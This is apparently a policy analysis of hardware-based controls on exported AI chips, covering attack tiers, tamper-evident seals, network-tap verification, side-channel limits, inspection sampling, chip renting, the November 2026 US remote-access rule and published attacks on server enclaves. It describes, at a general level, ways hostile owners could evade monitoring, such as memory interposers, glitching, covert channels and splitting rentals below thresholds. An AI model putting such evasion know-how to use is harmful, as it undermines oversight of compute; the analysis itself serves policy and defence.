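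| Well-funded groups outside government, in countries that tolerate them | Physical attacks on selected chips, such as working out a key from a chip's power use or disturbing the license check with a voltage glitch | Make cheating cost more than obeying |
| States with semiconductor laboratories | Editing circuits, probing opened chips, full reverse engineering, and backdoors added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find later |

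Ansari thinks present techniques could in principle deal with the companies, because the best chips already have signed firmware and secure start-up in some form. The groups in the middle are a more serious problem for designs that spread protection over thousands of tiny blocks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes such a design because an earlier one by the same researchers relied on firmware and could fail to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point. Each block would have about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for the circuits that resist power analysis and glitches. A single strong enclosure around one security processor could concentrate the defenses, but it would also give an attacker a single target.

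Ansari's case about hostile states relies on the argument that laboratory attacks cost too much to repeat on thousands of chips. If that is right, it rebuts the strongest form of the skeptics' claim, because a state with complete custody of 10,000 chips could still find it too expensive to unlock most of them.

Much of this is judgment, as Ansari partly acknowledges. The doubt about the 40,000 transistors is qualified with "in our assessment" and rests on experience with smart cards and payment terminals, which are much smaller and cooler than AI chips. The claim about states is firmer, but no price per chip supports it. The attack tiers are also based on an estimate of what each kind of attacker would bother to do, and nobody has tested it by timing three such teams on AI chips. The estimates may also become outdated because, according to O'Gara and colleagues, some of the laboratory equipment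 is getting cheaper.

The hypothetical owner does not fit neatly into one tier either. It is a cloud company, so Ansari would expect it to attack mostly through software. But it has the chips in its own building, and it can hire specialists for several million dollars if the secret client pays well. With its government's help, it might also get to use a state laboratory. An exporter who classified it as an ordinary company would have chosen protection that was too weak. It seems safer to judge an owner by the best laboratory it could plausibly use, even if it has never employed a hardware engineer.

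Ansari's standard for states raises a further difficulty. It requires only that a state expect inspections, cross-sections of sample chips or gaps in the registry to expose an attack, even if the chips can be broken. These all require outside access to the chips, or at least to honest records about them, and here the owner controls both.

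## The view that chips need only show tampering, if inspectors can return

An owner with custody and a good laboratory can probably break into some of its chips. Some researchers accept this but argue that an exporter can still deter the owner if every break-in leaves marks and outside inspectors return to look for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* models this approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA counts the material, sends inspectors, watches through cameras and takes samples. It cannot physically stop a government from taking uranium out of a declared plant, but a government that does so runs a serious risk of being caught.

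### Why one discovery can be enough

People who guard secret data usually have a harder job than the attacker, who can keep trying any method and needs to succeed only once. The odds reverse when the attacker has to keep the attack itself secret, because the attacker then loses the first time someone catches it. Cankaya builds on this reversal in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell had analyzed it earlier in their work on "covert adversaries".

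Suppose the regional cloud company needs 40 nights to alter its chips, and there is a 2 percent chance each night that a colleague, a camera or a later inspection exposes the work. Its chance of finishing undetected is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. Exporters can lower that chance by adding checks. Three independent checks that each catch 30 percent of attempts together catch about 66 percent. But if one bribed guard can defeat all three, the extra checks add nothing.

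The owner must also stand to lose something if tampering is discovered. Deterring a company that is about to close, or whose government will compensate it, takes a much higher chance of discovery than the 20 percent in the earlier example.

### How an attack leaves evidence

A seal is useful only if nobody can replace it with an identical one. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests casting some parts in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. The auditing body records where the particles lie, so anyone who cuts into the resin has to put them back in the same places to hide the cut. This reveals tampering done after the maker applies the resin, but not before.

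Because individual AI chips are hard to seal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers enclosing the whole server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it, rather than only recording the break-in.

A seal does not prevent an owner from swapping an opened chip for a clean one before the inspectors arrive, so each chip also needs an identity that the owner cannot copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says basic serial numbers are not good enough against an adversary and suggests a private key or a physical unclonable function instead. Inspectors can then use the registry to identify any chips that the owner fails to produce.

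MIRI thinks inspectors could check most of a data center's equipment visually or with simple instruments. Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal parts the owner did not declare, such as an extra hard drive. X-rays can show whether a part differs from a known good one, and companies already use them this way to find counterfeit electronics. Inspectors can also take a few parts away and cut them up in a laboratory. The owner then has to guess what a foreign intelligence service might find, and may decide not to risk tampering.

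### What exists so far

CNAS proposed in January 2024 that governments come to rely on governed chips in stages. Firmware updates could first add an early version of an operating license to exported chips, as an extra precaution. Manufacturers would then make the chips tamper-evident, which CNAS considered sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary.

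CNAS estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years if leading firms worked on it seriously. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years for the chips to come into wide use. If the firms had started immediately, they would have finished the engineering between mid-2025 and early 2028, and wide use would have followed between about 2029 and 2032.

Published work suggests that nobody has completed even the tamper-evident stage for AI chips. In June 2025, the second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the series that includes Aarne and Petrie's paper, put a tamper-evident enclosure first on its list of future projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the same month, estimated one to five years for developing a chip that tampering destroys and one to three years for secure chip identities. In April 2026, Ansari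 still listed designs with a protected enclosure among those without working prototypes. Companies may have made more progress than they have published.

At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers presented tests of a way to destroy a GPU using commercially available products. A tamper sensor could trigger the destruction, but this would respond to tampering rather than record it, and false alarms would make it expensive. In the earlier example, tamper sensors in a 10,000-chip cluster produced about one false alarm a day. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose about $11 million a year.

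According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the links among all of its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. This partly protects jobs that run on many chips, which earlier systems could not protect. The encryption makes the connections harder to tap, but it does not leave a mark when someone opens a chip.

### A design that does not rely on the chips

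Until chips can keep a trustworthy record, other equipment in the data center could keep one. Cankaya, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, has drafted a system for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. The system has to work for both sides, and the draft assumes that the owner's government and companies are working together to break the rules and that the inspecting side would steal the owner's secrets if it could.

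Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a very capable adversary without physically watching the hardware. The design therefore starts with a guarded site, where cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds watch the perimeter and record who enters and which machines they touch. Other sensors detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and send the inspecting side only an alarm. The rest of the design depends on the owner agreeing to share control of the site in this way.

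Next, the inspecting side groups the AI chips into units of perhaps a few hundred and, without changing the chips, attaches a network tap to the cables that connect each unit to the outside. Taps copy passing data without interrupting it, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. Cankaya wants parts that suppliers already sell, installation within weeks or months, and a cost below 10 percent of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent.

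The tap sends the inspecting side a hash of the data instead of the data themselves, which contain customers' messages and business secrets. A hash is a short string computed from the data that changes if anyone alters them. The owner keeps the data, receives a copy of everything the tap sends, and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.

Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the data behind them to an isolated set of three computers inside the data center, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting side, and one by a third party. Each computer works out from the data what the AI chips are supposed to have done, repeats the calculation, and checks whether the rules allowed it. If the computers agree, they release the verdict and nothing else. If they disagree, they release nothing.

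The owner fails the check outright if the data are missing or do not match the hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the computers disagree, the two sides investigate. An owner that switches off a tap creates a gap in the hashes, which the inspecting side would notice. To avoid detection, the owner would have to make the tap send false hashes and later produce data that match them and still make sense when the computers repeat the work.

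Inspectors spend most of their effort checking that every cable out of a unit passes through a tap and that nobody has replaced the equipment. They do not try to prove that a complex chip is free of hidden features, because researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Even an electron microscope would have great difficulty finding such a change. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using TEEs for such monitoring.

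The parts that both sides inspect closely are much simpler. For example, one kind of splitter that copies the light in a fiber is just two strands of glass fused together. Seals and unclonable identities help, but the design does not depend on them alone.

### How far the design has got

Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find mistakes in it. The paper does not settle how to install and power the taps securely or who should run the inspecting side's end of the link. An owner could build a copy of the whole system and practice attacks on it in secret, so inspectors would probably face only attacks that had already worked on the copy.

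Monitoring training is harder than monitoring finished models. A model that answers users' questions can run inside one unit and exchange little data with the outside. Training a large model may use chips in many units that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the inspecting side would have to tap much faster links or draw a boundary around the entire cluster. This is a serious gap for export controls meant to slow the training of advanced models. The company Amodo Design is studying whether simple glass splitters work on such fast links.

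*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a similar tap, explicitly excludes undeclared chips. The taps would give good evidence about the 10,000 chips in the data center but none about another 2,000 in a warehouse.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is less optimistic than Cankaya about the timetable. It considers rules on data-center computing unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It too wants special monitoring equipment in data centers, and a data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential calculations.

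### Data that bypass the taps

Taps are useful only if nearly all data pass through them, and a hostile owner could look for ways around them. Researchers have sent 300,000 bits a second by radio from ordinary computer memory without adding any hardware, and others have sent 17 million bits a second as sound through about six centimeters of steel. Power cables and cooling water can carry signals too, and an optical fiber thinner than a millimeter is easy to hide.

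In a survey of these side channels published by MIRI, Cankaya argues that inspectors do not have to block them completely. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take about three and a half years, which is longer than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. But the same channel could carry about 100 words of plain text a second, so an owner could still send short instructions to a model and receive its answers. MIRI suggests limiting this with other defenses, such as periodically erasing the machines' memory. Nobody has yet tested how much secret work an owner could do.

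The limit on a side channel comes from a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*),

where *C* is the largest possible number of bits per second, *B* the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S* the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. For a channel one billion hertz wide to carry no more than 1,000 bits a second, *S* must be below about 0.0000007, which means the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

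Inspectors can get closer to that figure by weakening the signal and adding noise. In MIRI's example, sheet metal surrounds a group of eight racks, the power cables have filters, and radio jammers are aimed at the equipment inside. The jammers can pause at moments the owner cannot predict so that sensors can detect hidden signals. Cooling water falls through the air into a tank, which interrupts sound traveling along the pipes. Glass plates under the racks shatter if someone drills up from a tunnel.

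MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. If the hypothetical 10,000 chips came in racks of 72, they would fill about 18 such groups, and the parts would cost $630,000 to $2.7 million in total. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Destroying ten racks to examine them would cost about $40 million each time.

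These figures come from a three-week study of published research, and nobody has built the system. Cankaya had trouble finding out the bulk cost of the power filters, and is unsure whether inspectors or attackers would have the advantage with hardware hidden deep inside other components. The study makes a good case for building a prototype, but it is weak evidence that the defenses would stop a state.

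### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors cannot examine every chip closely, so they have to draw a sample. Let *p* now be the share of chips that the owner has altered (rather than the chance of discovery, as in the earlier inequality), *d* the chance that the test recognizes an altered chip, and *n* the number of chips inspected. One randomly chosen chip exposes the owner with probability *pd*. At a site much larger than the sample, the draws are nearly independent, so the chance of at least one discovery is about

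1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a site the size of the hypothetical cluster.

| Share altered (*p*) | Altered chips out of 10,000 | Test sensitivity (*d*) | Chips inspected (*n*) | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 3,000 | 95% |

A sample of 300 chips is about as informative for a fleet of 200,000 as for one of 10,000, so inspectors do not need to test many more chips at large clusters. In the earlier example, the owner who alters 80 chips to bridge separated groups would have a 91 percent chance of being caught if the test always worked.

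Repeated inspections also make tampering easier to catch. An owner who alters only ten chips has a 74 percent chance of passing one inspection of 300 chips. If inspectors come every three months for three years and draw a new sample each time, and the owner cannot remove the marks of tampering, the chance of passing all 12 inspections falls to about 3 percent.

However, the formula assumes that test results are independent, and a good forgery would make them correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner's laboratory has found a way to reseal chips perfectly. The average sensitivity is then 0.5, as in the second row of the table, but the test will either detect every altered chip or miss them all. The chance of discovery is about 48 percent instead of 78, and inspecting more chips cannot raise it above 50 percent. Using several different kinds of test would help more than using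 the same test on more chips.

False alarms weaken the evidence too. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of untouched chips, 300 chips from an honest site will produce three alarms on average. A site with 1 percent of its chips altered would produce about six. Inspectors would find it hard to accuse anyone based on that difference, and a cheat could blame a fault. Cankaya suggests that the two sides test the system in advance to learn what causes false alarms, and agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

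The assumption most likely to fail first is that the inspectors choose the sample from a complete list of chips. If the owner picks the 300 chips, it can pick untouched ones. If the 40 chips it reported as broken are in a laboratory and no longer on the list, there may be no altered chips on the list, and then inspecting every listed chip would find no tampering. A complete list has to come from the makers' production and sales records, with proof of what happened to each chip that left service.

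Recording where chips are and who owns them will be easier for new chips than for those already sold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls existing chips a challenge, but says inspectors could perhaps establish the locations and owners of many of them after the sale. CNAS estimates that smugglers diverted at least 10,000 chips in 2024, which suggests that a list made today would miss many.

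### Owners who stop hiding

Evidence of tampering does not deter an owner who does not fear discovery. If the host government sends soldiers into the data center and hands the chips to a state laboratory, the laboratory can keep working even if every seal is broken and every tap stops transmitting. Cankaya's design excludes this case by assuming that even the worst members of an agreement want to hide what they are doing.

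Supporters of tamper-evidence can reply that such openness alerts the exporting government on the first day, without anyone having to interpret a damaged seal. The government can then stop shipments of chips, spare parts and software, and warn its allies. A secret attack might have given the owner years of use before anyone reacted. But the alert does not switch off the chips, and if they have two years of working life left, the owner may get two years of computing from them.

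A refusal to admit inspectors can also be ambiguous, because a government might close the building to foreigners for security reasons and never tamper with a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to turn the chips off if the treaty's verification body cannot be sufficiently sure that nobody is using them for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors or approved equipment would then have to confirm that the chips stay off. The draft compares this with American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Under this rule, shutting inspectors out is a breach whatever the reason. But a state that has expelled the inspectors is unlikely to let them back in to confirm that the chips are off.

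An owner could also spend a year secretly using the 40 missing chips to develop an attack, then expel the inspectors and unlock the other 9,960 in a few weeks. Inspectors would have to find the preparations, which involve few chips and may take place elsewhere, because the exporter would have little time to respond once the attack was visible. CNAS's later stage, chips that resist tampering without anyone visiting, is meant to reduce this dependence. In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed protection against attackers with the resources of a state as an open challenge.

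## The view that trusted operators should keep the chips and rent out their use

Tamper-evident chips help only if inspectors can return, and a hostile owner or its government can keep inspectors out. Some analysts propose avoiding this problem by never giving a possible adversary custody of the chips. An operator that the exporting country trusts would keep them in its own data center and sell foreign customers time on them over the internet, so the customers would have no physical access to the servers and no authority over the guards.

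RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), by Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND study of chip mechanisms, argued that the United States could keep its lead in chips permanently by renting them to China instead of selling them. It came out the same week President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Supporters said the sales earned money and kept China dependent on American technology, and that refusing to sell would only speed up work on Chinese chips. Egan and Heim thought the deal gave up leverage.

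### What a landlord can still do

A seller loses most of its influence over a chip at delivery. Egan and Heim argue that a company renting out chips can continue to identify its customers, monitor how they use the machines and cut off anyone who breaks the terms.

The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 30,000 chip-years of computing over a three-year working life. If two governments fall out six months after a sale, the buyer still has 25,000 chip-years to use, whereas a tenant would have used at most 5,000 and would get no more. The landlord can cut the tenant off by closing the account, without needing an off-switch inside the chip.

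Renting also denies a hostile customer the physical attacks that an owner could carry out, leaving only software attacks. The operator has a strong reason to stop these, since a customer who breaks out of its own rented machine might read another customer's data. An honest operator will also install security fixes that a hostile owner would refuse.

Closing a customer's account does not recover a model the customer has already trained and copied. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, which the customer can copy in under ten minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator therefore has to notice a forbidden training run while it is still going on.

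Monitoring customers is difficult. An operator can count chips and hours from its billing records and measure power and network traffic, but it may not be able to see what the chips are computing, because confidential computing hides a customer's data from the operator. The operator could refuse to offer that protection to some customers, or ask them for the limited proofs about a model that Aarne proposed. But honest customers also have business secrets, and some would go elsewhere.

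The power to cut customers off also gives them a reason to find another supplier. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively, so American companies should be able to sell into the Chinese market. Renting addresses part of this argument, since Chinese developers would still build on American hardware. But a company that knows Washington can close its account at short notice will probably keep paying for a domestic alternative.

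### The right building and the wrong customer

A company that could not legally buy a chip can still use it while it stays in the approved building. In the hypothetical cluster, inspectors might find every seal intact and every chip present, and location checks might place all 10,000 in the right country, while 2,000 of them train a model for a barred developer abroad. A usage meter would correctly record the amount of work but not whom it was for. Custody protects the hardware, but the operator needs separate checks to control who benefits from it.

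For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them under American rules. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the agency did not expressly say whether this covered a data center that sent only computing time to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

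National Law Review describes companies building data centers in these countries to deliver computing time to China. A tenant can also lease only space and power and install its own servers. It then has custody of them, so it is not the kind of tenant Egan and Heim meant.

According to the news site MeriTalk, a November 15, 2026 letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. These are not official findings, and the rentals appeared to be legal at the time. The reports are better evidence that large Chinese developers want to rent chips than that anyone was deceiving a data-center operator.

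Some Chinese companies may have bought chips abroad instead of renting them. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that it was unresolved whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the license requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A subsidiary that buys chips has custody of them, and the exporter can refuse the sale. But refusing sales to Chinese companies doesn't stop a Malaysian company from buying the chips legally and renting them out.

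### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule on renting chips. It took effect on November 19, before the agency had considered public comments. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data center, anywhere, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary.

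The same requirement applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country. Under American export law, a change in a chip's end use or end user can count as a transfer even if the chip stays in its rack. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, must get a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. Those that continue without a license face restrictions on future exports.

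National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads.

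The rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Chips going to companies with US headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives regular reports, which Katten describes as monthly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must file them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

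The table applies these rules to some invented cases. It counts in H100s and assumes that the supplier knows who the users are.

| Operator and location | User | License under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean company, in Malaysia | Local banks | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, in Malaysia | Local banks | No, if the reports are filed |
| American company, in Malaysia | Chinese developer renting 2,000 chips | Yes, because of the user |
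| Japanese company, in Japan | Chinese developer renting 500 chips | No, because this is below the limit |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Japanese startup using 2,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese developer | Yes, because the computing is for the developer |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Chinese retailer using 2,000 chips only to recommend products | No, if the use is reported |

The last row reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS judged that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

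Suppliers and data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. A chip supplier must ask a foreign data center about its customers and keep records of the data center's checks. It must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data center refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

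The rule limits the kind of renting that Egan and Heim recommended but leaves some room for it. BIS will review license applications case by case, so it could let a Chinese company rent 2,000 chips from an operator that accepts close monitoring. Chips that never leave the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, since nobody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Custody is strongest for those chips because the host government is also the exporting government.

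### Too late, or beyond the law

Members of Congress who favor strict controls mostly wanted such a rule sooner. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In her letter, Cantwell accused Commerce of leaving the rental route open despite warnings about possible violations.

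People who share their concern could also object to the size of the allowance. Hardware worth 12 million units can do up to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a tenant just under the American limit could come close to that threshold in a year without anyone needing a license.

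Lawyers for the companies involved question whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that, in supporting the bill, BIS apparently assumed Congress needed to change the law. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A court would probably have to decide whether the agency is regulating the use of an exported chip, which it has long done, or a service that a foreign company sells.

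National Law Review also criticizes BIS for claiming that the 2023 wording had banned such rentals all along. If BIS is right, landlords who relied on its earlier advice may have unknowingly broken the law. The 90-day period for existing landlords does not fit well with that reading.

BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still amend the rule. Jones Day's December 1 summary gives the same limit and deadline as the original text.

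### Disguised tenants and dishonest landlords

The new checks work best against a Chinese company that rents under its own name. A developer that wanted to hide could pay a Singaporean company with five employees, owned by two local residents, to rent 2,000 chips for it. The rule covers this arrangement because the computing is for the developer, but a check on the tenant's ownership would not reveal the developer. The landlord would have to ask why such a small company needs so many chips, who pays its bills and where its users log in from.

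The developer could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated data centers, which would give it 3,500 chips while keeping each site below the limit. If it trained one model across all five, the sites might legally count as linked, but no operator could tell this from its own records. Training that way would be slow, because the chips must constantly exchange data and the connections between sites are much slower than those inside a cluster. Splitting is less of a problem for work that divides easily, such as running many small experiments or answering users' questions. A government could add up the rentals if every operator reported its large customers, but it would still have to discover that five customer names belonged to one developer.

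The exemption for recommender systems creates another loophole. The same chips can train a recommender or a language model, so somebody has to check that a tenant's work matches its description. Software can recognize AI training, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, as a tenant falsely claiming the exemption would have every reason to do.

All of these checks rely on a landlord that wants to find the truth. A landlord that earns most of its income from one disguised customer has little reason to look closely, and it keeps the billing records. The Justice Department is investigating Singapore-based Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion. BIS can threaten to withhold future chips, but that threat matters less to a landlord that already has all the chips it wants. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter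 export controls, which may work better against a country with much to lose from a dispute with Washington.

This approach therefore depends mostly on choosing trustworthy operators. The new rule abolished the data center validated end-user authorization, a program that approved particular foreign data centers in advance. In the five newly listed countries, BIS now relies partly on where a company has its headquarters, which is only a rough guide to whether it can be trusted. An American startup with one leased hall can qualify for the exemption, while a large Japanese cloud company with a long record of compliance needs a license.

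An operator that sides with a customer has custody of the chips, so it could attack them physically like any other hostile owner. But it may not need to. If it leaves that customer off its customer list, the chips can do the forbidden work with their mechanisms intact, and an inspector who examined every chip would find no tampering.

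## Whether a chip's protections hold when its owner attacks it

Rohlf expects a hostile state to find a flaw in a chip's mechanism and use it everywhere, while Ansari expects the work to cost too much to repeat on thousands of chips. The experiments that could best settle this haven't been done. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip license locks among the mechanisms that still had no working prototype in April 2026, so researchers have had nothing to attack. The closest evidence comes from the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in ordinary servers, which several groups broke in 2025 and 2026.

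### What possession adds

Someone who attacks a computer over the internet can only send it data and commands, but someone who holds the machine can also tap the connections between its parts. A processor exchanges data with its memory and with other chips over metal lines on the circuit board, and a device placed on those lines can record or alter the traffic. This can be cheap because the attacker doesn't have to open a chip.

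The holder can also interfere with the chip's power supply or clock. A chip calculates correctly only within certain voltage and timing limits, and a brief disturbance can make it skip a step, such as checking that a license is genuine. The power a chip draws also varies slightly with the data it processes, so careful measurement can reveal a secret key. These attacks take more skill than listening, and the holder usually has to try a disturbance many times before it works.

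Finally, a laboratory can open the package to photograph the circuits, or cut and reconnect individual wires with a focused beam of ions. This is slow and often ruins the chip, but it can reach secrets that never leave the silicon. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* warns that imaging can expose keys stored in fuses, the one-time switches that a maker sets at the factory. Nvidia stores the H100's identity key this way. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that every chip has a different key and that Nvidia destroys its copies during manufacture. A key from a physical unclonable function would be harder to photograph, because the chip recreates it each time it starts and doesn't store it while off. Makers of small internet-connected devices already use this kind of circuit to generate keys.

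An owner also controls the software from the beginning. TEE.fail, one of the 2025 attacks, works only if the attacker has taken over the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). That requirement would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but an owner already meets it, having installed the operating system.

### Three attacks on server memory

Server processors encrypt whatever a TEE writes to main memory. In the current generation, writing the same data to the same place produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An eavesdropper can't read the text but can recognize repeats, and may be able to work out a secret from them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of two of the attacks.

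Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this class of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted its servers to protect a terabyte. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call the server version "a step back" in *TEE.fail* and want more research on combining resistance to these attacks with large memory capacity. The weakness therefore came from a design choice made for machines in guarded buildings. A chip maker that expected a hostile owner could choose differently, probably with some loss of speed or capacity.

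In the autumn of 2025, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that reads an Intel server's memory traffic through a small device fitted between the memory and the motherboard. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* says anyone could build the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers obtained the key that signs the server's attestations, which took them less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

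Battering RAM came out at about the same time, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Its device interferes with the traffic instead of only listening, and makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. The attacker can then read and change data that the TEE should protect. The same team had published an attack called BadRAM in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven said the new problem could not easily be fixed because it was in the hardware.

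The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, in an attack they called TEE.fail. They took an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false attestations for any machine. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier software attacks of this kind.

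| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Attestation by Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations | Not involved |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Not involved |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD | Passed for work that ran without protection |

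Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, so the price fell by a factor of at least 170. A wealthy owner could have paid the higher figure too, but the drop shows that published estimates of attack costs can be badly wrong. The forecasts for governed chips could be wrong too.

KU Leuven added that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The attacker fits the device to a memory slot and never touches the AI chip, so a seal on the chip would stay intact. Inspectors who planned to check seals on AI chips would need to seal the whole server or put cameras on the racks.

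### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. They answered that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of attacker.

Intel said of the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and does not stop that person from altering data or replaying old data. It had published this limit in 2021. Intel did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard number for a known security flaw, but suggested that customers turn on an extra integrity check, available on recent processors, to protect against the tampering that Battering RAM uses. In its response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the same limit applied. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

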